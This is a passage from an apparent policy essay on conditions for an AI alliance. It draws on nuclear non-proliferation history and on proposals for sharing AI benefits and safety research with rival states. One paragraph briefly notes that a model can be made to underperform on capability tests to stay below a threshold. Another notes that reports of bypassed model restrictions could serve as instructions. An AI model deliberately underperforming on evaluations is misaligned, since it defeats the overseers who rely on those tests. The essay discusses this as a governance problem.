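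The wording on China is uncertain too. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces a harsher version of the declaration, in which the signers aim to build only networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The text that Australia published lacks that phrase, and it isn't clear why. A signer that installed Huawei equipment would probably be breaking its commitment under the harsher version, but could plausibly argue that it was not under the Australian one. Singapore and Kazakhstan have also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, so signing the declaration evidently doesn't require a state to choose one side.

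Press reports often say Pax Silica has 35 members, but this confuses two documents. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signers of the declaration by August 2026 and 35 of a separate statement on AI opportunity from the June summit. Estonia, for example, signed the AI statement and became an observer, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives the figure of 35 members but also explains that Bahrain signed the statement without having been admitted. The smaller number is still in some doubt. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, although Taiwan took part in the first summit only as a guest.

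On 15 November 2026 the first ten states to join also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a shared definition of sensitive technology, which includes anything that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage if it were stolen by or transferred to them. The ten also proposed five working groups, including one on security. V-Dem classes four of them (India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) as autocracies, and none of the ten is in the European Union. The inner circle of the main American-led grouping on AI is therefore far from an alliance of liberal democracies.

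This declaration creates no treaty-like obligations or trade bans either, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. Practical results have been slow. Bean found "few tangible outcomes", and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of an announced $250 million fund the United States had paid out.

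Such a low bar is defensible if signing transfers nothing sensitive, because the United States can then let almost anyone in and negotiate real access with each state separately. But it has also given Qatar and the UAE the standing of founding partners without asking for any domestic changes in return. A condition on repression would now look like a change of terms, and both states have less reason to accept one than they did in December 2025.

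### Whether a human-rights condition can work

The best-known attempt to get human-rights promises from autocracies as part of a wider bargain is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. They included the Soviet Union and its European allies, the United States, Canada and nearly every other country in Europe. The Soviet Union mainly wanted acceptance of Eastern Europe's postwar borders. It got pledges against intervening in other states' internal affairs and against violating their frontiers, though states could still change frontiers by peaceful agreement. It also got provisions on trade and scientific cooperation.

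In return the Soviet bloc accepted a principle of respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and made more practical promises about reuniting families and letting journalists work. None of it was legally binding. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that the text alarmed some Politburo members. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that "we are masters in our own house".

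Gromyko was right for about ten years. The signers had agreed to publish the Act, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full, so citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of violations and sent it to the governments that had signed. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia also appealed to the Act. Western diplomats raised individual cases at the review conferences, which began in Belgrade in 1977. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977 and later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. In September 1982 the last three members of the Moscow group who were still free and in the country announced that it was closing.

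Historians disagree about how much all this contributed to the end of communist rule in 1989. Daniel Thomas, in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), argues that it contributed a great deal because the Act gave scattered dissidents a common language and grounds for appealing to foreign governments, and made repression more damaging to the regimes. Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), attributes the collapse mainly to the communist establishments themselves. He argues that organised opposition outside Poland was tiny, and that the regimes fell because of debt, incompetence and the loss of Soviet backing. An alliance probably doesn't need to settle this. Even if Thomas is right, the benefit took more than a decade to arrive, and the people who tried to make Moscow keep its commitments went to prison in the meantime.

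The Helsinki agreement was also badly designed as a condition, if it was meant as one. The West recognised the borders at the start and could hardly withdraw that recognition when Moscow arrested Orlov. Handing over model weights in exchange for a promise about surveillance would have the same defect. Supplying chips in instalments or giving access over a network would avoid it, because either could be stopped if the promise were broken.

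The United States tried a stricter condition in the same period. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union responded by abandoning a trade agreement in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when the Soviet Union wanted an arms treaty, then fell sharply as relations worsened. These figures don't prove much, because other things were changing too, but they are consistent with the view that an autocracy will trade concessions on individual people more readily than it will accept a foreign law about how it governs.

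Amodei's demand that members of a coalition reject AI-powered repression is closer to the second kind. A ruler could sign a general pledge as easily as Brezhnev did, but would find it harder to accept the independent courts that Amodei wants behind it. Monitoring could also be harder than it was under Helsinki. The Moscow group depended on typewriters, trusted friends and meetings with foreign correspondents, and a government with good AI surveillance could find such a group before it produced its first report. A government that broke the condition this way could silence the people best placed to report it.

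Narrower conditions seem more promising. The alliance could refuse to supply named police and intelligence agencies, require the release of particular prisoners before a delivery, or keep models on its own computers and monitor requests for signs of mass surveillance. Outsiders can check each of these to some extent. None would make a state free, and a ban on particular end users can be evaded, since a ministry that receives new chips for its hospitals can pass its old ones to the police. But the alliance would at least avoid doing some of the repression itself.

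### The UAE, Singapore and China

The UAE, Singapore and China come out quite differently on the four tests, although V-Dem classes all three as autocracies.

| Test | UAE | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of government | Fails | Fails on V-Dem, borderline on Freedom House | Fails |
| Conduct at home | Fails | Mixed | Fails badly |
| Reliability in guarding technology | Improving, but with a poor history | Fairly good | Fails |
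| Usefulness to the alliance | High, for capital and energy | High, for finance and logistics | Low for supply chains, very high for rules on shared dangers |

The UAE clearly fails on conduct. In 2016 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found an attempt to put spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights campaigner, and suspected the UAE's government. Mansoor has been in prison since 2017, and in 2024 an Abu Dhabi court gave 43 other defendants life sentences in a mass trial of government critics. On reliability, the Elcano Royal Institute names the UAE as a route smugglers used to take chips to China. Middle East AI News reports that the Emirati company G42 has since proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are and who is using them. That would help with leakage but would not protect government critics such as Mansoor.

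Singapore restricts protest and public speech, but far less than the other two. It hosts Chinese-owned data centres, which is a concern, and has brought charges over the suspected diversion of Nvidia servers. An alliance that excluded it because of V-Dem's label would lose a good deal and gain very little safety.

China fails on reliability almost by definition, since it is the destination the alliance's controls are meant to block. Its police in Xinjiang have used data systems to select people for investigation and detention, one of the clearest cases of the repression Amodei describes. Yet because of its open-weight models, China is the outside state that matters most to an agreement on dangerous models.

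A single list of qualifying states would therefore be a mistake. For chips, access should probably depend on a state's reliability, with a limit on who the end users are. For models that could sort or watch a population, a state's conduct at home should count for more, and the UAE would fail however well it guards its data centres. China can join talks on pathogens without qualifying to receive anything.

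## Setting the exchange of benefits for limits

An alliance that is willing to deal with a state must decide what the state has to give up in return for access. Governments have made this kind of exchange since the 1950s, offering help with nuclear reactors and medicine to states that promised to use it peacefully. Most recipients never built a bomb, but India made the plutonium for its first one in a reactor that Canada had supplied as foreign aid. The best-known proposals for an AI exchange are modelled on the nuclear one, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

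### How the nuclear bargain works

By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower expected the knowledge to spread further. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard this material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The donated material would no longer be available for weapons, and Eisenhower thought the plan could start before the dispute over worldwide inspection was settled.

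The speech did not ask recipients to give up nuclear weapons. That condition came in stages, beginning with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. Its statute let inspectors apply safeguards to whatever the agency supplied, but to other material and equipment only if the states concerned asked. A state could therefore run an inspected reactor next to an uninspected one. Eisenhower's pool stayed small because suppliers preferred to sell directly and set their own terms.

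The statute also forbids the agency to attach political conditions to its help that conflict with the statute. An AI agency with the same rule could hardly make access depend on how a ruler treats his critics, so any human-rights condition would have to be in the suppliers' own contracts.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made the exchange explicit. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text kept by the UN's disarmament office, contains it in three articles:

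- Under Article II, states that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".
- Under Article III, these states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. Every member also promises not to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material.
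- Under Article IV, members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

The supply rule in Article III was weak for sales to states outside the treaty. The seller only had to make sure that safeguards covered the material connected with its own sale, and the rule did not restrict the buyer's other nuclear activities.

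Article IV has caused more trouble. Many governments read it as a right to enrich uranium, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% for a power station can also enrich it to 90% for a bomb. A member can therefore get most of the way to a weapon without breaking the treaty, as long as it allows inspections. Nobody defined how much exchange is the "fullest possible", either. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that safeguards take most of the IAEA's regular budget and leave technical help dependent on extra contributions. Iran has its own reasons to dislike inspectors, but many developing countries that have no dispute over inspections make the same complaint.

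The superpowers wanted the treaty for the same selfish reason that they later worked together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two could destroy each other. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but according to Boudreaux, Moscow rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. China would probably take the same view of an AI agreement that fixed its place behind the United States.

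### A reactor supplied for peaceful use

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. CCNR (1996), a Canadian group that campaigns against nuclear power, puts the cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as aid. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, and the project became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India-Reactor-United States. The reactor started up in July 1960, outside IAEA safeguards. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Canada required peaceful use, and the American heavy-water contract did so explicitly. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards as lax.

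CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts. In a reactor of this kind, some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, assumes that it made 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium for every megawatt of heat sustained for a day, so a year at full power would give

40 × 365 × 0.9 g ≈ 13 kg

CIRUS ran at roughly 70% of capacity on average for three decades, making about 9 kg of plutonium a year. Anyone could have calculated in 1956 how much it would make at that level. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. CIRUS therefore produced slightly more than one significant quantity a year. Rajaraman estimates that it had made 342 kg by the start of 2008, or about 43 significant quantities.

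The suppliers were worried before India's test. The National Security Archive reports that Canada discovered in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* describes a November 1970 note in which the United States warned India that using plutonium made under their agreements in a "peaceful nuclear explosion" would be incompatible with those agreements. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to make weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

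India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. The label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because Article V of the NPT promised members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals. But Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment noted in a report covered by Dawn that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. Article II would have forbidden the explosion whatever India called it, but India had not signed the treaty.

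India extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel with a chemical process that American scientists had published in the 1950s. The bomb depended on a reactor, heavy water and a published method, all of which democracies had provided for peaceful purposes. A supplier reviewing any one of them alone might have thought it fairly safe.

AI agreements could easily repeat the mistake made with the word "peaceful". A government that promised to use a model only for "civilian research" could have a university look for flaws in foreign software and call it research. An agreement would be safer if it named the forbidden act, as Article II does, and let the supplier decide whether it had happened.

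### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Pakistan got its enrichment technology without any supplier offering it. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that did work for URENCO, the enrichment group that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to make reactor fuel. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at URENCO's plant in Almelo translating German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. Many of those companies then sold parts to Pakistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

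URENCO's designs leaked to Pakistan through a subcontractor's employee who had a plausible reason to read the documents, and frontier AI companies have many contractors too. A recipient's promise would not have prevented the leak, because Pakistan had made none to URENCO. URENCO belonged to democracies and shared its designs only among them, so an alliance that refuses every outside state would still risk such a leak.

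Khan's case also shows why the list of suppliers mattered so much. Centrifuges spin extremely fast and need special steel, bearings and power supplies, so the drawings alone would have left Pakistan years from a working plant. Controls on parts could at least have slowed Pakistan down. AI training methods are likewise of limited use without chips, but stolen weights are much closer to a finished product.

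### Whether civil nuclear aid spreads the bomb

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to make nuclear weapons had done so. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued them from the 1950s on, and that Atoms for Peace trade accelerated the spread of the necessary facilities. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Political scientists disagree about whether the trade helped limit that number or other factors, such as American defence guarantees, kept it low despite the trade.

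Matthew Fuhrmann made the best-known case against civil nuclear aid in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that had received such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. About 80% of the states that started one had received civil aid first. The four exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which all began before such aid was available.

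These figures are weaker evidence against nuclear aid than they look. By the 1960s nearly every state with the industry to attempt a bomb had signed some nuclear agreement, so there are few states to compare the recipients with. A government that secretly wants a bomb also has a good reason to ask for a reactor, in which case the ambition led to the aid. Fuhrmann tested for this and thinks aid still has an effect, but secret intentions are hard to capture in any dataset.

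Even a large relative effect could leave most recipients without a weapons programme. Fuhrmann's figures imply that about 20 programmes started in the second half of the twentieth century. With an average of roughly 130 independent states over 55 years, that is a chance of about 0.3% per state per year, or 6% over two decades. If, for illustration, civil nuclear help tripled the yearly chance, the chance over two decades would rise to about 17%. Five out of six recipients would still not have started a programme, though a supplier might reasonably consider a one-in-six risk too high.

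Other researchers have asked which kinds of help are dangerous. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that "sensitive" assistance made states more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This means help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment and reprocessing plants. He doubts that ordinary civil cooperation has the same effect. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a substantial link between the pursuit of weapons since 1972 and IAEA projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

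Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes add to a state's technical ability, but argues that they also draw scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and give the state more to lose from sanctions, since its power stations may depend on imported fuel and parts.

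These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Fuhrmann counts agreements of all kinds, including those for research reactors like CIRUS, while Miller looks at power programmes. Together they suggest that help is most dangerous when it covers the last step before a weapon, and that help can even restrain recipients if it leaves them dependent on the supplier. In AI, training methods and weights are close to that last step. A medical service that runs on a supplier's computers is far from it, and the recipient would miss the service if it stopped.

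### How suppliers tightened the terms

The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978. It required recipient governments to rule out any nuclear explosive, which ended the argument over peaceful explosions, and called on suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. That same year, the US Congress required recipients of American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The group as a whole adopted that condition only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which closed the gap for states outside the NPT 18 years after India's test.

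The group then made an exception for India in 2008. Rajaraman calculates that under the accompanying agreement with the United States, 8 more Indian power reactors would come under safeguards and another 8 would stay outside them. Critics objected that imported uranium for the inspected reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. Rajaraman is not fully convinced, but in general a supplier can inspect all the material it sends and still help a weapons programme, because the recipient no longer needs to use as much of its own material for power.

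The strictest terms are in the nuclear agreement that the United States signed with the UAE in May 2009. The UAE legally bound itself not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and accepted more intrusive IAEA inspections. In return, it could buy American nuclear technology and fuel. If the UAE broke its promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand back what it had supplied. A South Korean company then built four reactors at Barakah, which now provide about a quarter of the country's electricity.

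This is probably the most encouraging nuclear case for anyone designing an AI offer, because a non-democratic partner state accepted a clear limit and got something valuable in return. But the UAE gave up little, since it had no enrichment plant to close and could buy fuel from several countries. Saudi Arabia resisted the same promise for years, and Taiwan is the only other government to have made it to the United States in binding form.

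The UAE also obtained a clause entitling it to terms as favourable as those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If Washington lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, the UAE can ask to renegotiate. Gulf states bargaining over AI would probably want similar clauses, and the most generous deal would then tend to set the terms for all of them.

In the closest AI equivalent, a state would give up training frontier models and use the alliance's models instead. The UAE would find that harder than giving up enrichment, because its state-backed laboratories already train their own models. It would also be more exposed to losing access, since almost all the alliance's leading models come from a few companies in one country.

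### Promises of exchange that suppliers did not define

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain much the same promise as Article IV of the NPT, and their members have argued about it for decades. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars members from keeping restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with their obligations.

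Many of the richer members also belong to the Australia Group, an informal group formed in 1985 after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. Its 42 countries and the European Union keep common lists of chemicals, germs and equipment that need an export licence. Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, among others, have objected that a state which has joined the conventions should not face restrictions written by a group it had no say in. The group's members reply that the conventions also forbid them to help anyone make such weapons, and that they can hardly comply without checking who is buying.

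The trouble with the texts is that they support both readings. In 1992, as negotiators were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Australia Group said its members would review their export controls, aiming to remove them for states that fully complied with the convention. The group still has its control lists, so some developing countries feel that they accepted the limits but never got the benefits in exchange.

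An AI agreement should avoid the phrase "fullest possible". It could promise a stated number of hours on a named class of model, and add that export licences will continue. This would look less generous, but a recipient could tell whether it had received what was promised.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a more exact incentive to join. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals, one of its listed classes, with states outside the convention. A government that stays out can estimate what this costs its chemical industry.

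### The proposals for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the most direct adaptation of the nuclear bargain. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to common safety standards, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from getting the chips, cloud computing or models they would need to undercut the first two commitments. The benefits compensate states for accepting the rules. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

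The proposal is vague about the benefits. O'Keefe suggests subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training, and cash. Asked on a podcast what sharing would look like, he said he was "really not sure" (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*). He would rather let recipients say what they want. That is sensible given the resentment over Article IV, but it leaves open whether members could afford a bargain that recipients would accept.

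O'Keefe also recognises the CIRUS problem, warning that a recipient might take compute and weights and then defect. The benefits must therefore be ones it can use only while it stays in the agreement. That condition would exclude weights and favour small data centres for running models, which he discusses on the podcast, over the much larger ones developers need for training.

O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join his scheme. Of their commitments, the one to regulate at home would be the hardest to rely on, since he thinks the scheme works best when private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. In the UAE, the regulator and the main developers answer to the same rulers. Democracies with military AI projects would have a milder version of this problem, but their courts and press might expose a breach.

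Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower exchange. An international agency would set safeguards and check whether each government properly regulated large training runs. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This is close to the supply rule in Article III of the NPT, but it makes exports depend on the whole state's compliance from the start, a condition that nuclear suppliers did not adopt until 1992.

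Belfield argues that chips suit such a rule better than nuclear goods do. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Chips also become obsolete too quickly to be worth stockpiling. The rule would affect only about one chip in 400,000.

He expects smuggling, complaints from large buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and more tension with China, but notes that China would gain a route to buying chips that it lacks under present controls. In 2024 he could describe smuggling as relatively small, but the later estimates of several hundred thousand smuggled chips make that hard to maintain. A state that can smuggle what it needs has less reason to accept inspectors.

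The Secure Chips Agreement also differs from the NPT in what it permits. The NPT lets recipients have reactors but not bombs, whereas Belfield would let a compliant state train frontier models itself if it did so safely. An autocracy could therefore pass every inspection and still use its model for surveillance or war planning. The agreement would mainly reduce accidents, theft and misuse by criminals, so an alliance worried about misuse by the government itself would have to add limits.

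*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concentrates on what suppliers could offer. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. A recipient that breaks the deal is left with something very different in each case.

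| Offer | What the recipient keeps after a breach | Closest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments already made | Development aid |
| Use of a model over a network | Answers already received | Medical isotopes from a foreign reactor |
| Chips in its own data centres | Chips that soon fall behind | A power reactor that needs imported fuel |
| Training methods | Everything | Centrifuge designs |
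| Weights | Everything, in a form it can copy | None |

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may be redundant where markets already spread the benefits. In January 2025 ChatGPT was officially available in all but seven UN member states, though not in some occupied parts of Ukraine. The seven included China, Russia and Iran, but not Saudi Arabia or the UAE. An alliance cannot get the UAE to accept a new limit by offering ordinary access, because the UAE already has it. The alliance would have to offer something scarcer, such as large discounts, guaranteed capacity or early use of new models, or threaten to withdraw existing access.

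They also raise two opposing risks. Sharing technology with a state that is behind may bring it close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. But a state that gives up its AI programme in return for benefits becomes vulnerable if the supplier withdraws them or uses them to coerce it. Money avoids the first risk better than chips do, though a government can spend money on chips.

### Finding a weapons-grade line for AI

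AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the basis of all these exchanges. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which suppliers can keep scarce, and a state either has a bomb or it doesn't. AI has no input that is as easy to withhold, and its military value rises gradually with performance. Hatz and a co-author likewise point out in a series of posts that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. A state cannot promise to stop short of a dangerous level of capability if nobody can identify that level.

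Hatz and the co-author suggest basing the limit on a model's capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the general form, which is that if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place. In an exchange between states, the recipient could go on developing AI and receiving benefits until a test showed, for example, that one of its models could break into a defended company network unaided. The recipient would then have to secure the model to an agreed standard or stop work on it.

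The objection overstates how sharp the nuclear threshold is. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, and Rajaraman assumes 5 kg for an Indian weapon. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that a skilled designer could build a weapon with about 1 kg and that the IAEA should lower its figure. The agency kept it because inspectors need some number to plan around. Governments could likewise choose a test score for AI without claiming that a model one point below it is harmless.

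Measurement is a more serious problem. Different inspectors weighing the same plutonium will get the same result, but the estimates for DeepSeek V4 varied widely with the choice of tests, and its developer wanted it to do well. A state that had promised to stay below a threshold would want its models to do badly, and failing a test on purpose is much easier than passing one. A model can also become more capable after the test, through further training or better tools.

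Compute is easier to count. Belfield notes that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold for closer scrutiny of a training run. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A state could then reach it while staying well below the limit. Lowering the limit every year would solve this in principle, but each reduction would need a new negotiation and would restrict more harmless work.

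The best arrangement is probably to use compute to decide which models to test, and capability to decide what happens next. This would work better for hacking, which testers can measure fairly clearly on simulated networks, than for repression. Repression has no comparable threshold because harmless office work takes nearly the same ability, so the alliance would have to limit users and uses instead.

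American companies already have models with exceptional hacking ability, so under a threshold for hacking, recipients would have to stay below a level that members of the alliance have passed. The NPT has the same inequality, which many of its members still resent. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, propose an "NPT+" that would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, set rules on its use and give others a share of the benefits. The UAE could give up enrichment because it could buy the fuel elsewhere. A state asked to give up a defensive hacking model would want to know who would protect its hospitals and banks instead, and for how long.

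## Choosing which research can be shared

Rival states already share a good deal of AI research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

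Universities usually vet such projects by asking who the collaborator is, whether the institution has military links and whether the subject is on a control list. Bucknall and colleagues think these checks neglect the details of the technology. Those details matter because "AI safety" covers both labelling computer-generated pictures and finding out how well a model can explain how to make a toxin. They offer a way to tell such topics apart, but they assess only the risks of cooperating and leave the benefits to later work.

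### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint safety research could harm a state that takes part:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, since a method that makes models more reliable may also make them more useful for harmful work.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, which matters most to the side that is ahead.
- It could expose other secrets. For example, estimating how much damage an AI-driven attack would do to a power grid takes detailed knowledge of the grid.
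- It could give openings for sabotage, such as hiding a back door in jointly written software.

Helping the rival in particular and exposing other secrets are both forms of leakage, so they raise *q* in the break-even rule. The rule doesn't cover sabotage, because sabotage can do harm even if the recipient learns nothing. An alliance should count that harm separately.

### How four areas of research compare

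The paper rates four areas against these risks. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table gives the paper's ratings and summarizes its reasons.

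| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal: they confirm claims about a system and mostly don't improve it | Minimal: the parties can check only properties that all of them know about | Minimal to moderate: designing checks for hardware may mean disclosing how the hardware works | Minimal to moderate: a rival could hide a back door and fake compliance, though open code and rewards for finding bugs would help |
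| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to what they all know | Minimal: they can avoid topics that touch on national security | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools, but others might notice | Moderate: building on national systems may reveal details of them | Moderate: a rival could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
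| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include ways to get more out of a model | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn those techniques | Moderate: tests for weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a rival access to a model |

Protocols and verification are the safest to share because both can work with what the parties already know. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a compute limit needs only a yes or a no. A tester checking whether a model can help design a toxin has to know what a good answer looks like, and the alliance wants to keep that knowledge from spreading. Tests for biological or cyber danger are therefore riskier to share than tests that require no secrets, such as those for biased answers.

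These ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, not the result of a study of what leaked in past projects. None is higher than "moderate", so readers can use the table to rank the areas but not to rule any out. The areas are also very broad. For example, a standard for protecting model weights is a protocol, but a detailed enough one would show a thief what defences to expect.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, risk evaluations and risk thresholds as areas where competitors have little to lose by cooperating. This is weak confirmation, since it cites the earlier paper and several people worked on both. But the contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Huawei and the Emirati company G42, so the idea has some support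 among researchers in both partner and rival states.

### A procedure for a single topic

Since the areas are so broad, an alliance would do better to sort individual topics. A workable procedure might have six steps:

1. List what would actually change hands, including documents, code, data, access to a model and conversations between researchers.
2. For each item, ask what the recipient would learn or become able to do under each of the four risks. Ignore anything that it already has or can find in public.
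3. See whether a reduced version would bring most of the benefit.
4. Check that both sides mean the same thing by the main terms.
5. Check the export rules on both sides.
6. Agree in advance what to do if the work produces something sensitive.

The worst answer in step 2 should decide the matter. If reviewers averaged the four answers, three harmless ones could hide a dangerous one.

### Worked example: an incident-reporting format

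Suppose an alliance and China want a common form for reporting AI incidents. It asks for the date, the kind of system, what went wrong, how much harm resulted and how the developer responded. Bengio and colleagues include shared incident reporting among the needs common to every area of risk.

*Capabilities everywhere.* The recipient learns which facts to record after an accident, which won't improve anyone's model.

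The blank form does not add to a rival's capabilities, but a completed one might. If the form required the steps to reproduce a failure, a report on how someone bypassed a model's restrictions would serve as instructions for doing it again.

Including a box for the affected organisation on the report form would be a mistake, because after a few hundred reports the recipient would have a fair idea of which hospitals and power companies rely on which models.

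The recipient could sabotage incident reporting by filing false reports or leaving out its own worst accidents. It could also press for a definition of "incident" that covers political speech it dislikes.

The alliance could therefore publish the blank form without the two risky boxes. It could decide separately about completed reports, perhaps releasing them only after the developer has fixed the fault.

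Agreeing on which research to share may be harder than preventing leakage. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents and found only weak overlap on information disclosure. Its evidence is somewhat old, since it used documents collected in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has rescinded. Since then, the two governments have set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

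### Worked example: a test set for biological-weapons knowledge

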